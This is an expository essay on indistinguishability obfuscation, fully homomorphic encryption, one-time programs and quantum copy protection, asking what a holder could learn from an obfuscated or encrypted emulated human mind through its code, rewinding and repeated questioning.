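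In *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) reach a similar design by a different method. Their hints are as random as they can be while still decrypting correctly. Generating these hints requires a trapdoor, whose security they prove from NTRU, a lattice assumption from the 1990s. The obfuscator itself needs a new assumption, equivocal LWE. They give some evidence for it and list possible starting points for an attack.

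Both new assumptions were unbroken when the two papers appeared at the CRYPTO conference in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published an attack on either since. But researchers have had much less time to test them than LPN, which has been studied for decades, and their predecessors also looked plausible at first.

*Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that LWE and iO for pseudorandom functions, in a natural average-case form, together give iO for all circuits, provided that both are subexponentially secure. Anyone looking for post-quantum iO can therefore concentrate on obfuscating pseudorandom functions, which nobody has yet done with post-quantum security from standard assumptions. According to the abstract, last revised in May 2026, every current lattice candidate relies on new assumptions, many of which have been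 broken.

Confidence in some lattices has also fallen a little. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published papers describing a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, and said its unreleased Claude models had found the algorithm. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, the algorithm beats other known methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pointed out that it affects the lattices behind the efficient FHE schemes but does not affect plain LWE. An encrypted mind would probably depend on one of those efficient schemes, so the result matters at least as much for encrypted minds as for obfuscated ones.

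### What it costs

The 2020 construction proves that iO is possible, but nobody has tried to run it. According to *Better Security Through Obfuscation* in Communications of the ACM, Sahai considered its overhead too high even to estimate. In 2016, a team used techniques that are now insecure to obfuscate a point function with an 80-bit secret. The obfuscated program took up more than 10 GB and needed three minutes to process one input.

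Much of the computation goes into walking down the tree, where each key has to carry out a complete encryption for the next input bit. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), a lattice construction by a team from the Ethereum Foundation and elsewhere, replaces these encryptions with matrix multiplications. For an obfuscated pseudorandom function with L input bits, the paper finds that this step takes at least on the order of L^5 times as much computation as decryption in the older method, and about 1/L² times as much in Diamond iO. The June 2026 revision estimates that the step runs at least 2^118 times faster than in the older method and takes less than 10^−31 percent of the obfuscated program's total evaluation time.

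The second figure also shows how slow the rest is. Even if the improved step took a billionth of a second, one evaluation would take more than 10^24 seconds, about two million times the age of the universe. Suegami and colleagues write that decryption is still the dominant cost and that iO remains far from practical. In an essay that same month, Buterin wrote that schemes with conservative parameters have expected running times "longer than the lifetime of the universe", according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*.

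Diamond iO's security is uncertain too. Its proof uses private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption called all-product LWE, and it yields iO for general circuits only in the pseudorandom oracle model described earlier. Suegami (2025) argues in the slides for *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* that the recent attacks on evasive LWE can be prevented by rounding certain values or by fixing an honestly designed pseudorandom function.

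The team has also written a partial implementation. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter that accompanies a podcast interview with two of the team's members, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. If the circuit has four input bits, a table of all its outputs would have only 16 rows.

Even this prototype fell short of full obfuscation. According to Suegami's slides, in mid-2025 it encrypted only a key and not the whole circuit, supported only linear operations on the encrypted data, and left out the step that turns the restricted form of obfuscation into iO. The team had also found that its first pseudorandom function could not be proven secure, and thought its parameters might be too optimistic. These limitations explain how the prototype could finish in hours when the estimates for a complete version are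 enormously longer.

The team belongs to PSE, a group at the Ethereum Foundation. PSE's plan, *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. This would be the first such program too large to replace with a lookup table, since a table for 64 input bits would take up about 2.3 billion gigabytes at one bit per row. Under another version of PSE's plan, an estimate of the required hardware and performance would be enough. As of 25 August 2026, PSE's blog page on *indistinguishability obfuscation* had no post about a 64-bit result, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere, so it is unknown whether the team met its target.

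In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) obfuscated a standard test circuit called C-17 with very little overhead. They call this the first practical demonstration of iO to their knowledge, and the claim does not seem to have drawn any published criticism. C-17 has six gates and five input bits, so its truth table has 32 rows. The scheme needs a tamper-proof device to store a secret key. Somebody who runs a HardCODE circuit can't read or copy that key, so they are not a holder in our sense.

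### Programs that never stop listening

All these constructions obfuscate circuits, and a circuit accepts inputs up to some fixed length. The emulated person's circuit takes as input everything anyone has typed to her since a certain day. If people typed 10,000 words a day to her, the transcript after fifty years would be about 9 billion bits long.

Cryptographers can also obfuscate Turing machines. The obfuscated program then grows with the length of the machine's description but not with its running time, so letting her think longer about each reply would not make the program larger. But in most of these schemes the program still grows with the maximum length of the input. Whoever obfuscated her would have to decide beforehand how much anyone could ever say to her, and a higher limit would make the program larger.

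This limit is hard to remove because a security proof for iO has to use the fact that the two programs agree on every input. For general programs, known proofs require enough time to check that fact. This time grows exponentially with the length of the input, and the keys have to grow to compensate. Cryptographers call this the *input-size barrier*.

In 2022 Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin showed how to prove security without going through every input, for pairs of programs that have a mathematical proof that they compute the same function. Their security proof follows the steps of that mathematical proof, so its length does not depend on the number of inputs. The mathematical proof has to exist in *PV*, a formal system that Stephen Cook designed for reasoning about efficient computation. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some pairs that compute the same function have no such proof, so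 the guarantee does not cover them.

This restricted guarantee, called pv-iO, might be enough for some of the emulated person's secrets. Suppose her code uses the passphrase only to check what somebody has typed. The edited version that stores f(passphrase) then differs from the original in a single comparison. If PV can prove that the one-way function f never gives the same value for two different inputs, it can probably also prove that the two versions always give the same replies, and we don't have to understand the rest of her. It is hard to imagine what a proof would look like for an edit that spread through her whole brain.

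In 2025, *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues) strengthened this result. It divides a program into a public part and a secret part, and the obfuscated version grows only with the size of the secret part. For a large class of useful programs, the obfuscated version is less than twice as long as the original. A public random string can also replace the padding that many uses of iO require. For an emulated person, the general rules for simulating neurons could be public. But her memories lie in the strengths of the connections between her neurons, which make up most of her description, so the secret part would still be very large.

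They also show that the restriction to provable pairs could be removed with, for instance, a form of witness encryption whose encrypted messages don't grow with the length of the solution to the puzzle, along with a PV proof that it decrypts correctly. But such a scheme would have to overcome a barrier of the same kind. There is a lattice-based candidate whose security proof relies on evasive LWE, though Jain, Jin and colleagues know of no attack on the scheme itself.

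Known constructions of pv-iO required subexponentially secure iO for circuits until *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary polynomial security is enough, together with other standard assumptions. The usual technique, puncturing, changes a pseudorandom function at one input at a time. The new technique reprograms an obfuscated randomised function on all its inputs at once, so the attacker's small gains no longer add up over exponentially many steps. The 2020 construction still needs subexponential hardness to produce iO for circuits, so building pv-iO from that construction's assumptions still requires it.

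### The size of a mind

By common estimates, a human brain has around 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each connection would take at least 100 terabytes. The largest programs anyone has obfuscated with methods still thought secure have a handful of input bits, and some of those methods need special hardware. Faster computers alone won't make it possible to obfuscate a program the size of a brain.

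A better plan might be to run the emulated person under FHE and obfuscate only a small program that contains the decryption key. The holder would have both. The small program would decrypt her reply if the holder supplied a short proof that the encrypted reply came from running her on a particular message. The 2013 candidate used this idea to extend its protection from simple circuits to general ones, and Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, plan to use it for financial and other programs on Ethereum.

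If the program didn't require that proof, the holder could submit the mind's encrypted diary and have it decrypted. Requiring it limits the holder to reading the mind's replies, which is all an obfuscated mind is supposed to allow. The obfuscated program would be no larger for a human brain than for a much simpler mind, because it only has to check a short proof and decrypt a short text.

FHE, which is slow but already runs today, would then take up most of the computing time. The small program is still well beyond what anyone can obfuscate. It would have to read an encrypted reply and a proof, which together would normally run to thousands of bits, while the Ethereum team hoped to reach 64 in 2026. Suegami and Bottazzi say their own version lacks, among other things, practical ways to check such proofs and to evaluate a pseudorandom function inside the obfuscated program. They also take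 the lattice assumptions behind it to be true. If those assumptions were false, the holder could extract the key from the small program and decrypt the emulated person's entire memory.

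## What can the holder learn just by running the mind?

Suppose somebody obfuscates the emulated person perfectly, so that her code reveals nothing that black-box access would not. The holder can still talk to her, because VBB obfuscation doesn't limit black-box access itself. If she would describe her diary in some conversation, the holder can look for that conversation.

Black-box access to her circuit is also more powerful than writing to her. The circuit's input is the whole conversation so far, so someone querying it can submit one transcript and then another that begins the same way but ends differently. A pen friend can't do this, because they can't take back a message she has read. The simulator in the VBB definition can, so the holder's ability to do it doesn't count as a leak under that definition.

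### Copying and rewinding

The holder can save the emulated person's state, have a conversation with her, and then load the saved state. Cryptographers call this *rewinding*. She has no memory of the conversation, but the holder remembers it. The holder can also start a hundred copies from the same state and talk to them all at once.

Suppose she tries to keep a fact secret but reveals it in one conversation in a thousand. Someone who talks to her once has a 0.1% chance of hearing it. If the holder rewinds her after each conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of hearing it at least once in 3,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. At ten minutes each, those conversations take 500 hours with one copy, or five hours with a hundred copies running in parallel. Rewinding also erases her memory of each conversation, so she can't notice that somebody keeps steering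 her towards the same subject.

The holder can learn the answer to a question even if the mind never gives it outright. Suppose the mind always evades a certain yes-or-no question, but its evasions sound like a yes 51% of the time if the true answer is yes and 50% of the time if it is no. Nobody would notice this in one conversation, but the holder can rewind the mind and repeat the conversation. About 27,000 repetitions are enough to tell the two cases apart with 95% reliability.

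Rewinding also makes it easier to win her trust. Suppose this takes 20 messages, and at each step only one of ten plausible messages works. Someone who has one attempt and guesses each time has a one in 10^20 chance of succeeding. If her replies show whether a message worked, the holder can rewind after each failure and try another, which takes at most 200 messages. But rewinding doesn't help the holder learn a fact that she would not reveal in any conversation.

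### Why she can't detect it

Counting her conversations wouldn't protect her, because the count is part of her state and the holder restores the old count along with everything else.

Encrypting her state doesn't stop the holder from returning her to an earlier one. Suppose her obfuscated code contains two secret keys. After each message, the code encrypts her new state with one key and uses the other to compute an *authentication tag*, a short string that nobody can forge without the key. The holder stores the encrypted state with its tag and hands both back with the next message. If the tag is wrong, the code stops. This prevents the holder from reading or editing her state, but a state saved on Monday still has a valid tag on Friday. To reject it, the code would need evidence that a later state exists, and the holder can withhold that evidence because all the code's information comes from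 the holder.

The same argument applies to any software. What a program does depends only on its code, its stored state and its input. If the holder supplies the same three things again, the program does the same thing, so no check inside it can give a different result the second time.

A trusted server outside the holder's control could help stop the holder from rewinding an emulated person to try a different message. Before each reply, her code would send the server a fingerprint of her current state and of the message she just received. The server would approve only one message for each state and sign its approval. After rewinding her, the holder could replay the old message with the old approval, but could not get approval for a different one. She would depend on a server that the holder can't rewind, and she could not reply if somebody switched it off.

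### Noise that depends on the conversation

The 3,000 conversations are independent only if something differs between them. If the random numbers for her neural noise are part of her input, the holder supplies them and can repeat the same words with different numbers until she slips.

A designer can prevent this particular trick. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* that a designer can always take a classical program C(x; r), with input x and random numbers r, and obfuscate C(x; F_k(x)) instead. Here F is a pseudorandom function whose key k is hidden in the obfuscated code. For the emulated person, x is the conversation so far. The same conversation then always gets the same reply, and the holder can't choose or predict the numbers that replace r.

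But any change to x produces new noise. If a message has twelve gaps between words and the holder puts one or two spaces in each, there are 2^12 = 4,096 versions that she would read the same way, more than the 3,000 the holder needs. The code could remove extra spaces, but the holder could then vary the small talk. To prevent that, the designer would have to restrict people to a short list of permitted conversations. Even with only 1,000 permitted conversations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip, the holder would have about a 63% chance of finding a slip.

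Generating the noise inside the program also has a drawback, since it can give her the high pseudo-entropy described earlier. But taking the noise from outside lets the holder choose it.

### Encrypted and obfuscated minds compared

Rewinding an encrypted mind gains the holder much less, because her replies stay encrypted.

| | Encrypted mind | Obfuscated mind |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read her replies? | Only someone with the decryption key | Anyone who runs her |
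| Who can choose what she hears? | The holder | The holder |
| Can the holder alter the computation? | Yes, in any way they can describe, but they can't see the result | They can edit the code, but learn nothing that questioning her wouldn't reveal |
| Who must keep a key? | Someone other than the holder, for as long as anyone wants to read her replies | Nobody, because the keys are inside the code |

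The holder can choose what an encrypted mind hears, because FHE lets them compute any function of her encrypted state, and her reply to the message *Good morning* is such a function. In the toy scheme from the opening section, the plain number 1 decrypts to 1 under every key, so anyone can write a message that she can read, though the message isn't secret.

The holder can alter an encrypted mind in the same way. If they know how her state is laid out, they can switch off a particular neuron or erase a particular memory without learning what the memory contained. They can also compute the first page of her diary instead of a reply and send it, still encrypted, to whoever has the key. If that person decrypts it and passes it on without checking it, the holder can read the page. A careful keyholder can protect her against rewinding by limiting how many replies they decrypt. At one reply a day,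 3,000 one-reply conversations would take more than eight years.

Nobody can limit how many replies the holder gets from an obfuscated mind. But if the obfuscation is VBB, the holder can't usefully tamper with her. Switching off a chosen neuron and watching how her replies changed would reveal something about her that questions alone don't, and VBB rules that out. The holder can still pass her inputs and outputs through another program that changes what she reads or what others read from her.

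### Programs that run only once

The surest way to stop rewinding would be a program that stops working after one use. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines a *one-time program* as one that the user can run on a single input of their choice. A simulator that sees the output for just one input must be able to produce whatever an efficient attacker gets from the program. Software alone can't meet this definition, because the user can copy the program before running it and run the copy on a second input. A one-time program therefore needs some part that the user can't copy.

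Goldwasser and colleagues used a simple device, which they called a *one-time memory*. It stores two keys. When the user enters a bit, it returns the first key for 0 or the second for 1, and it never returns the other key.

They combined these devices with Andrew Yao's *garbled circuits*. Whoever prepares the program chooses two random keys for every wire in the circuit, one for 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a small table of encrypted keys. Someone who has one key for each of the gate's two input wires can decrypt exactly one entry, the key for the correct output. So with one key for each input bit, a user can run the whole circuit on one input. With both keys for every bit, they could run it on any input, so the input keys go into one-time memories. A 100-character message has 800 bits, so it would need 800 devices.

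A user might also open some of the devices early and choose the remaining bits after seeing the effect. Garbled circuits alone don't protect against this, so the construction uses the devices to prevent it too. The construction requires only that one-way functions exist.

The devices need very little protection. Each has a single bit that records whether it has been used. Anyone may read this bit, but it must be impossible to reset. Memory cells that the device never reads must also not leak. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with a shielded processor that decrypts and runs a whole program. Such a processor uses its secret key at every step, so an attacker who can measure traces of its activity has many chances to obtain the key.

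The idea extends to programs that run k times. Each of the emulated person's replies could come from a separate one-time program, which would pass her encrypted state to the next program. Since each program would run only once, the holder could not try a different message from the same state. But each garbled circuit would have to contain her whole brain. Each would take up 100 terabytes or more, so a thousand replies would need at least 100 petabytes.

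A blog post also called *One-Time Programs* (2022) suggests that nobody uses one-time programs because the hardware they require doesn't exist. It describes an attempt to build them from hardware already found in phones and cloud services.

### Tamper-proof tokens

Hardware can also make VBB obfuscation possible for every program. *Stateful* tokens, such as one-time memories, store information about past use, while *stateless* tokens compute the same fixed function every time. *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2010) shows that stateless tokens are enough to obfuscate general programs under standard cryptographic assumptions. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because nobody can read the code inside the token.

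A stateless token keeps no record of earlier queries, so the holder can rewind any protocol that uses it to an earlier step. Goyal and colleagues therefore build on protocols that remain secure when an attacker resets one of the parties. Their tokens hide a program's workings but let the user submit any number of inputs. Stateless tokens alone could keep an emulated person's code secret, but the holder could rewind her as easily as without them.

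The same paper shows that stateful tokens can do more. It uses one-time memories that store only pairs of single bits to build one-time programs that are secure even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The paper also shows how to protect the user from whoever supplied the program. It gives the example of an obfuscated poker program, whose user wants to be sure that it can't rig the cards. Someone who received an obfuscated mind might similarly want proof that it met some agreed description.

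A token doesn't have to run the whole mind. The previous section ended with a plan to run her under FHE and obfuscate a small program that decrypts only her proper replies. *Program Obfuscation with Leaky Hardware* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2011) puts that small program into a device. The device stores a hash of the encrypted program and uses it to check the holder's proof that a reply is genuine. This turns an encrypted mind into an obfuscated one, and it satisfies a VBB definition that allows auxiliary input. Neither the device's size nor the work it does for each input depends on the size of the program, whereas earlier hardware methods required work proportional to the whole computation. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) presents a system, meant to be practical, that uses secure hardware to obtain a similarly strong form of obfuscation.

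Bitansky and colleagues describe a device that can be stateless, which protects its secrets from someone who resets it but also lets the holder rewind the mind. If the device had a small memory that nobody could reset, it could store a hash of the mind's latest encrypted state and decrypt only replies that follow from that state. It would then do the job of the trusted server described above without a network connection.

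But Bitansky and colleagues show that no single device is enough if an attacker can learn even one bit of their choice about its contents, where the bit may be any efficiently computable function of those contents. If a device could withstand every such leak, publishing its complete description would give a VBB obfuscator made only of software, which is impossible. They therefore divide the work among several devices that leak separately. The attacker may see and control all the messages between them.

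### Copy protection and quantum states

Quantum physics might provide an uncopyable part without a sealed box. No procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state (the *no-cloning theorem*). If the emulated person's program included such a state, the holder could not simply save her before a conversation and load her again afterwards.

In 2009 Scott Aaronson proposed *quantum copy protection*, which encodes a program in a quantum state that anyone can run as often as they like but nobody can split into two working programs. It can't protect a program whose behavior a user can learn from its inputs and outputs, because the user can write an ordinary program that does the same thing and copy that. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) points out that such functions are easy to obfuscate for the same reason, so protection against reading and protection against copying are different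 goals. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) reports a result by Ananth and La Placa that, under certain assumptions, some contrived programs can't be copy-protected even though nobody can learn them from their inputs and outputs.

Password checks took much longer to copy-protect than one might expect. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography with Correlated Challenges* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) gives the first scheme that meets the natural definition without an idealised oracle. Under this definition, a pirate splits the program between two people, who then receive the same string, either the password or a random one. They should not both be able to tell which it is noticeably more often than if they guessed.

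Copy protection could stop the holder from running a hundred copies of the emulated person at once, but it wouldn't stop them from rewinding one. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, describe a rewinding attack due to Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila. The user runs a deterministic program on one input and reads the output. Reading a quantum state normally disturbs it, but because only one output was possible, the state stays intact. Quantum computations are reversible, so the user then runs the program backwards, recovers the original state and tries another input.

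Without special hardware, quantum one-time programs are impossible for deterministic functions, because each input has only one possible output, and the holder can read it and then undo the computation to use the program again. This applies to the emulated person if her noise is fixed by the conversation, as in C(x; F_k(x)), or is part of her input.

Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues (2020), in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits*, prove that no obfuscator can meet the VBB definition for every classical circuit, even if it outputs a quantum state, assuming that quantum computers can't solve LWE. The result also covers obfuscators that take unlimited time.

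The new proof adapts the attack by Barak and colleagues, in which the holder uses the obfuscated program many times. If the program is a quantum state, the last step may destroy it, so the holder has to collect everything else first. The circuits in the proof respond to a secret input a with a secret output b. On request, they also give out a public key for quantum FHE, an encryption of a, and an obfuscated checking program that recognises encryptions of b. The circuits produce these outputs with certainty, so the holder can recover the quantum state after each request. The holder then runs the whole quantum program under encryption on the encrypted a, which may destroy the program, and gives the result to the checking program. If the checking program recognises an encryption of b, the holder knows that the quantum program responds to a with b, which a simulator without the program can't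 find out.

The checking program is itself obfuscated, but it belongs to one of the few classes of programs that cryptographers can VBB-obfuscate, assuming a variant of LWE is hard. Alagic and colleagues also show that, under the same assumption, even password checks can't have quantum VBB obfuscation if the holder has certain auxiliary input that depends on the secret. These results don't rule out iO, whether the obfuscated program is classical or quantum.

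### If her replies are partly random

The attack on one-time programs works only if the output for each input is certain. If the randomness in the emulated person's replies came from a quantum measurement that the holder couldn't control, rather than from her input or a fixed key, reading a reply could disturb her program too much for the holder to restore it.

Gupte and colleagues (2024) construct such one-time programs. The user chooses an input and measures a quantum token, and the random result supplies the program's random numbers. The rest is an ordinary program that the user can query but not read. The security proof treats this program as a perfect black box, so the construction still relies on ideal obfuscation and adds a limit on use. Gunn and Movassagh (2024), in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, prove a similar result for any randomised program, including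 generative AI models. The program's outputs must have enough min-entropy, and the proof again assumes a black box. The size of their quantum token doesn't depend on the size of the program, so an emulated brain would not need a larger token than a much simpler program.

Randomness doesn't protect the predictable part of a reply. Gupte and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program whose possible outputs on a given input all have the same parity. Because the parity is certain, the user can measure it alone, then undo the computation and try another input. Suppose the holder asks the emulated person whether her diary mentions her brother. She might phrase her answer in many ways, but if it always amounts to yes, the holder can measure the yes without measuring the wording, then ask another question. High min-entropy isn't always enough either. The 2024 paper constructs a family of functions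 whose outputs look highly random after one query, but whose quantum one-time programs reveal the whole function.

The holder can also collect statistics if the program is *testable*, meaning it comes with a way to check whether it has returned to its starting state. According to the 2026 paper, existing constructions have testable versions. From a single testable one-time program, a user can estimate how often some feature appears in the replies to each of many chosen inputs. The holder could therefore detect the difference between 50% and 51% in how often she evades, using one program instead of 27,000.

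Even rare slips can expose the secret. A standard quantum search technique called *amplitude amplification* makes a chosen kind of result more likely by repeatedly running a computation forwards and backwards. If the program is testable and the holder can write a test that recognises a slip, about 24 rounds raise the chance of getting one from 0.1% to over 99.9%. The holder then reads the one reply the one-time program allows, which almost certainly contains the secret.

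A one-time counterpart of best-possible obfuscation would turn any program into a one-time program that leaks no more than any other one-time program with the same behaviour. Gupte and colleagues showed in 2026 that no efficient method can do this for every program, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in a class called SZK. One such problem is deciding whether two programs with random outputs produce almost the same distribution or almost completely different ones.

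Suppose a one-time program's input bit selects which of the two distributions to sample. If the distributions are the same, we can draw a sample in advance and build a program that returns it for either input. That program has nothing else to leak, so a best-possible program must be just as safe. If the distributions differ, every correct program has to use the input bit, and a quantum test can detect whether a program did. A general method for making best-possible programs would therefore let us tell these two cases apart, which is believed to be hard.

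The paper avoids this obstacle by comparing only testable programs. It again uses an idealised black box to construct one-time programs that leak no more than any testable alternative. A new kind of obfuscation for stateful quantum programs would give the same guarantee without the black box, but nobody has built it yet. For deterministic programs, the best-possible guarantee reduces to ordinary best-possible obfuscation and does not limit how often the user can run them.

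The construction closest to what a mind would need appears in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, September 2026). It defines programs that remember earlier inputs and run on the user's own machine, but the user can't return them to an earlier state or continue them in two different ways. A program can be limited to k steps, with a quantum token whose size grows much more slowly than k. In another version, the user can run the program freely and later prove an upper limit on how much they have used it.

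These programs rely on quantum tokens with serial numbers. Anyone can make a token, but nobody can make two that work with the same number, and each token can authorise only one thing. So a token can authorise a single next step, together with the serial number of the token for the step after it. The trusted server protected the emulated person in the same way, by approving only one message for each state, but here the holder keeps everything on their own machine.

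The proof relies on an idealised black box, and Liu and colleagues leave open how to define and build such programs without one. The limit also applies only to what the holder effectively learns, because the holder can always undo a step whose result was certain. If the emulated person would answer a question the same way every time, the holder could read her answer, undo the step and ask something else.

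## Which properties of a mind can be hidden, and which cannot?

Every obfuscator has to preserve a program's function, so none can hide how the emulated person would reply to a message the holder thinks of sending. An obfuscator can hide only what her code contains beyond her replies. The table assumes that her code has been padded and obfuscated with efficient iO, the only obfuscation that cryptographers know how to build in software for every program. Verdicts marked as theorems follow from the definitions or from proofs under standard assumptions. Those marked as inferences also depend on what people are like.

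| Property | Can iO hide it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Her reply to a given message | No | Theorem |
| An upper limit on her size and on the work behind each reply | No | Theorem |
| Her size before padding | Yes | Theorem |
| A memory that affects no reply in any conversation | Yes | Theorem |
| A memory she releases only on a random passphrase | Yes, until somebody types the phrase | Theorem, if nothing else she says depends on the memory |
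| Which of two lines of reasoning she used | Yes, if both would lead to the same replies in every conversation | Theorem, but it probably applies to few human thoughts (inference) |
| An ordinary memory, such as the diary | Mostly not | Inference |
| What she would do in a situation nobody has tried | Not once somebody tries it, but nobody may ever find the situation | Theorem for the first part, unproven assumptions for the second |

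### Size and speed

The holder can count the gates in the obfuscated circuit, and so learns that a circuit of that size is enough to produce all the hidden person's replies. This limits how much she can have memorized, because there are only 2^m programs of m bits. A person whose code fits into 100 terabytes, for example, almost certainly can't recite 200 terabytes of random digits. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) treat this knowledge as part of black-box access, so an analyst who can't look inside the circuit still learns an upper limit on its size.

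Padding can add gates to a mind's circuit, but nothing can make the circuit smaller than the smallest one that gives the same replies. If a designer pads every mind to the same size, whoever holds the code can no longer tell from size alone which mind has more memories.

A circuit also does the same amount of work for every input, so the holder of the code can't tell from the running time which questions the mind found hard. An obfuscated Turing machine might take longer over hard questions, and the VBB definition for Turing machines doesn't count that as a leak. To hide the difference, a designer would have to make every reply take as long as the slowest one.

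### Memories that change nothing

We call a memory *inert* if replacing it with anything else of the same length would leave her replies unchanged in every possible conversation. iO hides such a memory as it hides a credit card number in a comment, because the same code with zeros in place of the memory has the same size and function. The holder can't read the memory, find out whether there is one, or even confirm a correct guess about it, however much else they know about her.

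The proof that iO removes watermarks uses the same argument. Barak and colleagues show that even the person who planted a watermark, searching with a secret key, can't reliably find it. The same is true of an inert memory in her obfuscated code, which unfortunately for her means that nobody could recover it, including whoever put it there. She couldn't tell anyone about it either, because a memory she can talk about isn't inert.

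A human brain probably contains very few inert memories. There are about 7 × 10^240 possible conversations of 100 characters. If a slight change to one connection between neurons altered her reply in only one conversation out of 10^100, it would still alter her reply in more than 10^140 of them. The two versions of her would compute different functions, so the definition of iO would not cover them.

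Clearer examples of inert memories come from outside the brain, such as a photograph stored with the emulation but never read by it. A memory is also inert if it would come up only in conversations longer than her circuit accepts.

### Memories behind a passphrase

A mind might be willing to recite one diary entry, but only to someone who types its passphrase. A theorem by Boyle and colleagues protects a message that a program releases on one secret input, but it doesn't cover this case. It applies only to programs that differ on polynomially many inputs. The mind's input is the whole conversation so far, and the passphrase could appear in far more conversations than that.

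The best-possible guarantee covers this case. Consider an edited version of her that stores the entry encrypted, with the passphrase as the key, and decrypts it when somebody types the phrase. If the phrase is random, someone who reads this version's code can't read the entry. If this version also gives the same replies as the original in every conversation, then obfuscating the original with enough padding hides the entry just as well, even if nobody ever makes the edited version.

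The condition about her replies means that nothing she says may depend on the entry until the phrase arrives, so she can't hint at it or sound sad because of it.

She also has to be careful about where people type the phrase. The holder sees everything people type to her on the holder's machine and everything she answers. A friend who typed the phrase there would give the holder both the phrase and the entry. To read the entry in private, the friend would have to run a copy of her on their own machine.

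### The reasoning behind an answer

Barak and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has found a faster way to factor large numbers. Anyone who can factor such numbers can break the RSA cipher. Alice wants to sell Bob a program that breaks RSA without giving him a way to factor.

Whether she can do this depends on what the program outputs. If it outputs private keys, no obfuscation can stop Bob from using it to factor, because an RSA private key is enough to factor the number it belongs to. If the program only decrypts messages, nobody knows whether Bob could use it to factor. In both cases, iO hides whether the program uses Alice's method or another method that would give the same outputs in a program of the same size.

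The emulated person might refuse somebody a favour out of principle or because of an old grudge. If she would say the same things in every conversation either way, iO hides which motive she had. But those conversations include ones where somebody asks why she refused, or where somebody else asks for the same favour. It is hard to imagine two human motives that would never lead to different replies. How she adds 17 and 25 in her head affects far fewer of her replies, but somebody could still ask her how she did it.

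The size of her circuit also limits what she could have thought. If it has 10^20 gates, she didn't reach a reply by trying all 2^128 possible passphrases.

### Ordinary memories

The diary is much harder to protect. If somebody asks what she wrote on her thirtieth birthday, her answer will depend on whether she remembers the diary. The versions of her with and without that memory therefore have different functions, and iO doesn't guarantee that the holder can't tell them apart. Goldwasser and Rothblum count iO's lack of an intuitive guarantee that a circuit hides information as a disadvantage.

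iO does still guarantee something about the diary. Imagine all the diaries of a given length that she might have written, and sort them into groups, so that two diaries are in the same group if she would give the same replies in every conversation with either of them in her memory. iO hides which diary in the group is the real one, but it may reveal the group.

For example, her code may still contain ten thousand words she once wrote about a summer by the sea. Suppose no conversation could get more out of her than that she was unhappy and has disliked the sea ever since. The holder can then learn those two facts, but not the words she wrote. If she can recite a page, however, every diary in the group contains that page. So iO protects what she could never bring up again, but guarantees little protection for what she remembers.

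The holder may have no attack even where no guarantee rules one out. Nobody has shown how to extract an emulated person's diary from her obfuscated code faster than by asking her about it. If the heuristic case for ideal obfuscation is right, there may be no faster way, though the holder can rewind her and ask as often as they like.

### Making a memory inert on purpose

A designer could keep her from disclosing the diary by adding a filter that checks each reply before she sends it and replaces any that reveal its contents with "I'd rather not say." The filtered person has a different function from the original, and an obfuscator would have to preserve this new function. Whether the change protects the diary depends on how the filter identifies the replies to replace.

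A filter that looks for diary content in her replies reveals information when it intervenes. The holder could write, "If your diary mentions your brother, tell me what it says about him. Otherwise just say good morning." The filter would intervene only if the diary mentions him, so the holder would learn whether it does. At one bit per character, a common rough estimate for English, a diary of 10,000 words contains about 60,000 bits. If she went along with such questions, around 60,000 well-chosen ones would be enough to reconstruct it. With a hundred copies of her and a minute per question, this would take ten hours.

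The diary is inert only if the filtered person's replies, including her refusals, don't depend on what it contains. Computer security researchers call this *noninterference*. The simplest way to achieve it is to have a version of her without the diary write every reply. The diary is then inert even if it is still in her code, and iO hides it completely.

Nobody seems to have studied what a person would lose this way, but some of the losses follow from the definition. She could not tell anyone about the diary, and if an old friend quoted a line from it, she could not show that she recognised it. If somebody asked for help with a problem she had once written about, she could not use what she had learned. If writing the diary had made her more patient, her replies could not show that patience, or at least would have to show the same amount whatever the diary contained.

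The designer could also protect only part of the diary by having her write replies from a short summary, which mentions that she quarrelled with her brother and regrets it. Her replies would then depend on the diary only through the summary, so iO would hide the rest of the diary. She would have to choose how much of her past to stop using in her replies, since the holder could find out whatever she still used.

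### What an inspector can establish

An overseer responsible for what the emulated person does might want to know whether she would ever threaten anyone. Obfuscation preserves her replies even in situations that have never come up, so the overseer can test any particular situation on a copy of her. But testing every possible 100-character message, at a trillion a second, would take more than 10^228 seconds. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that no efficient inspection of code can find certain behaviours.

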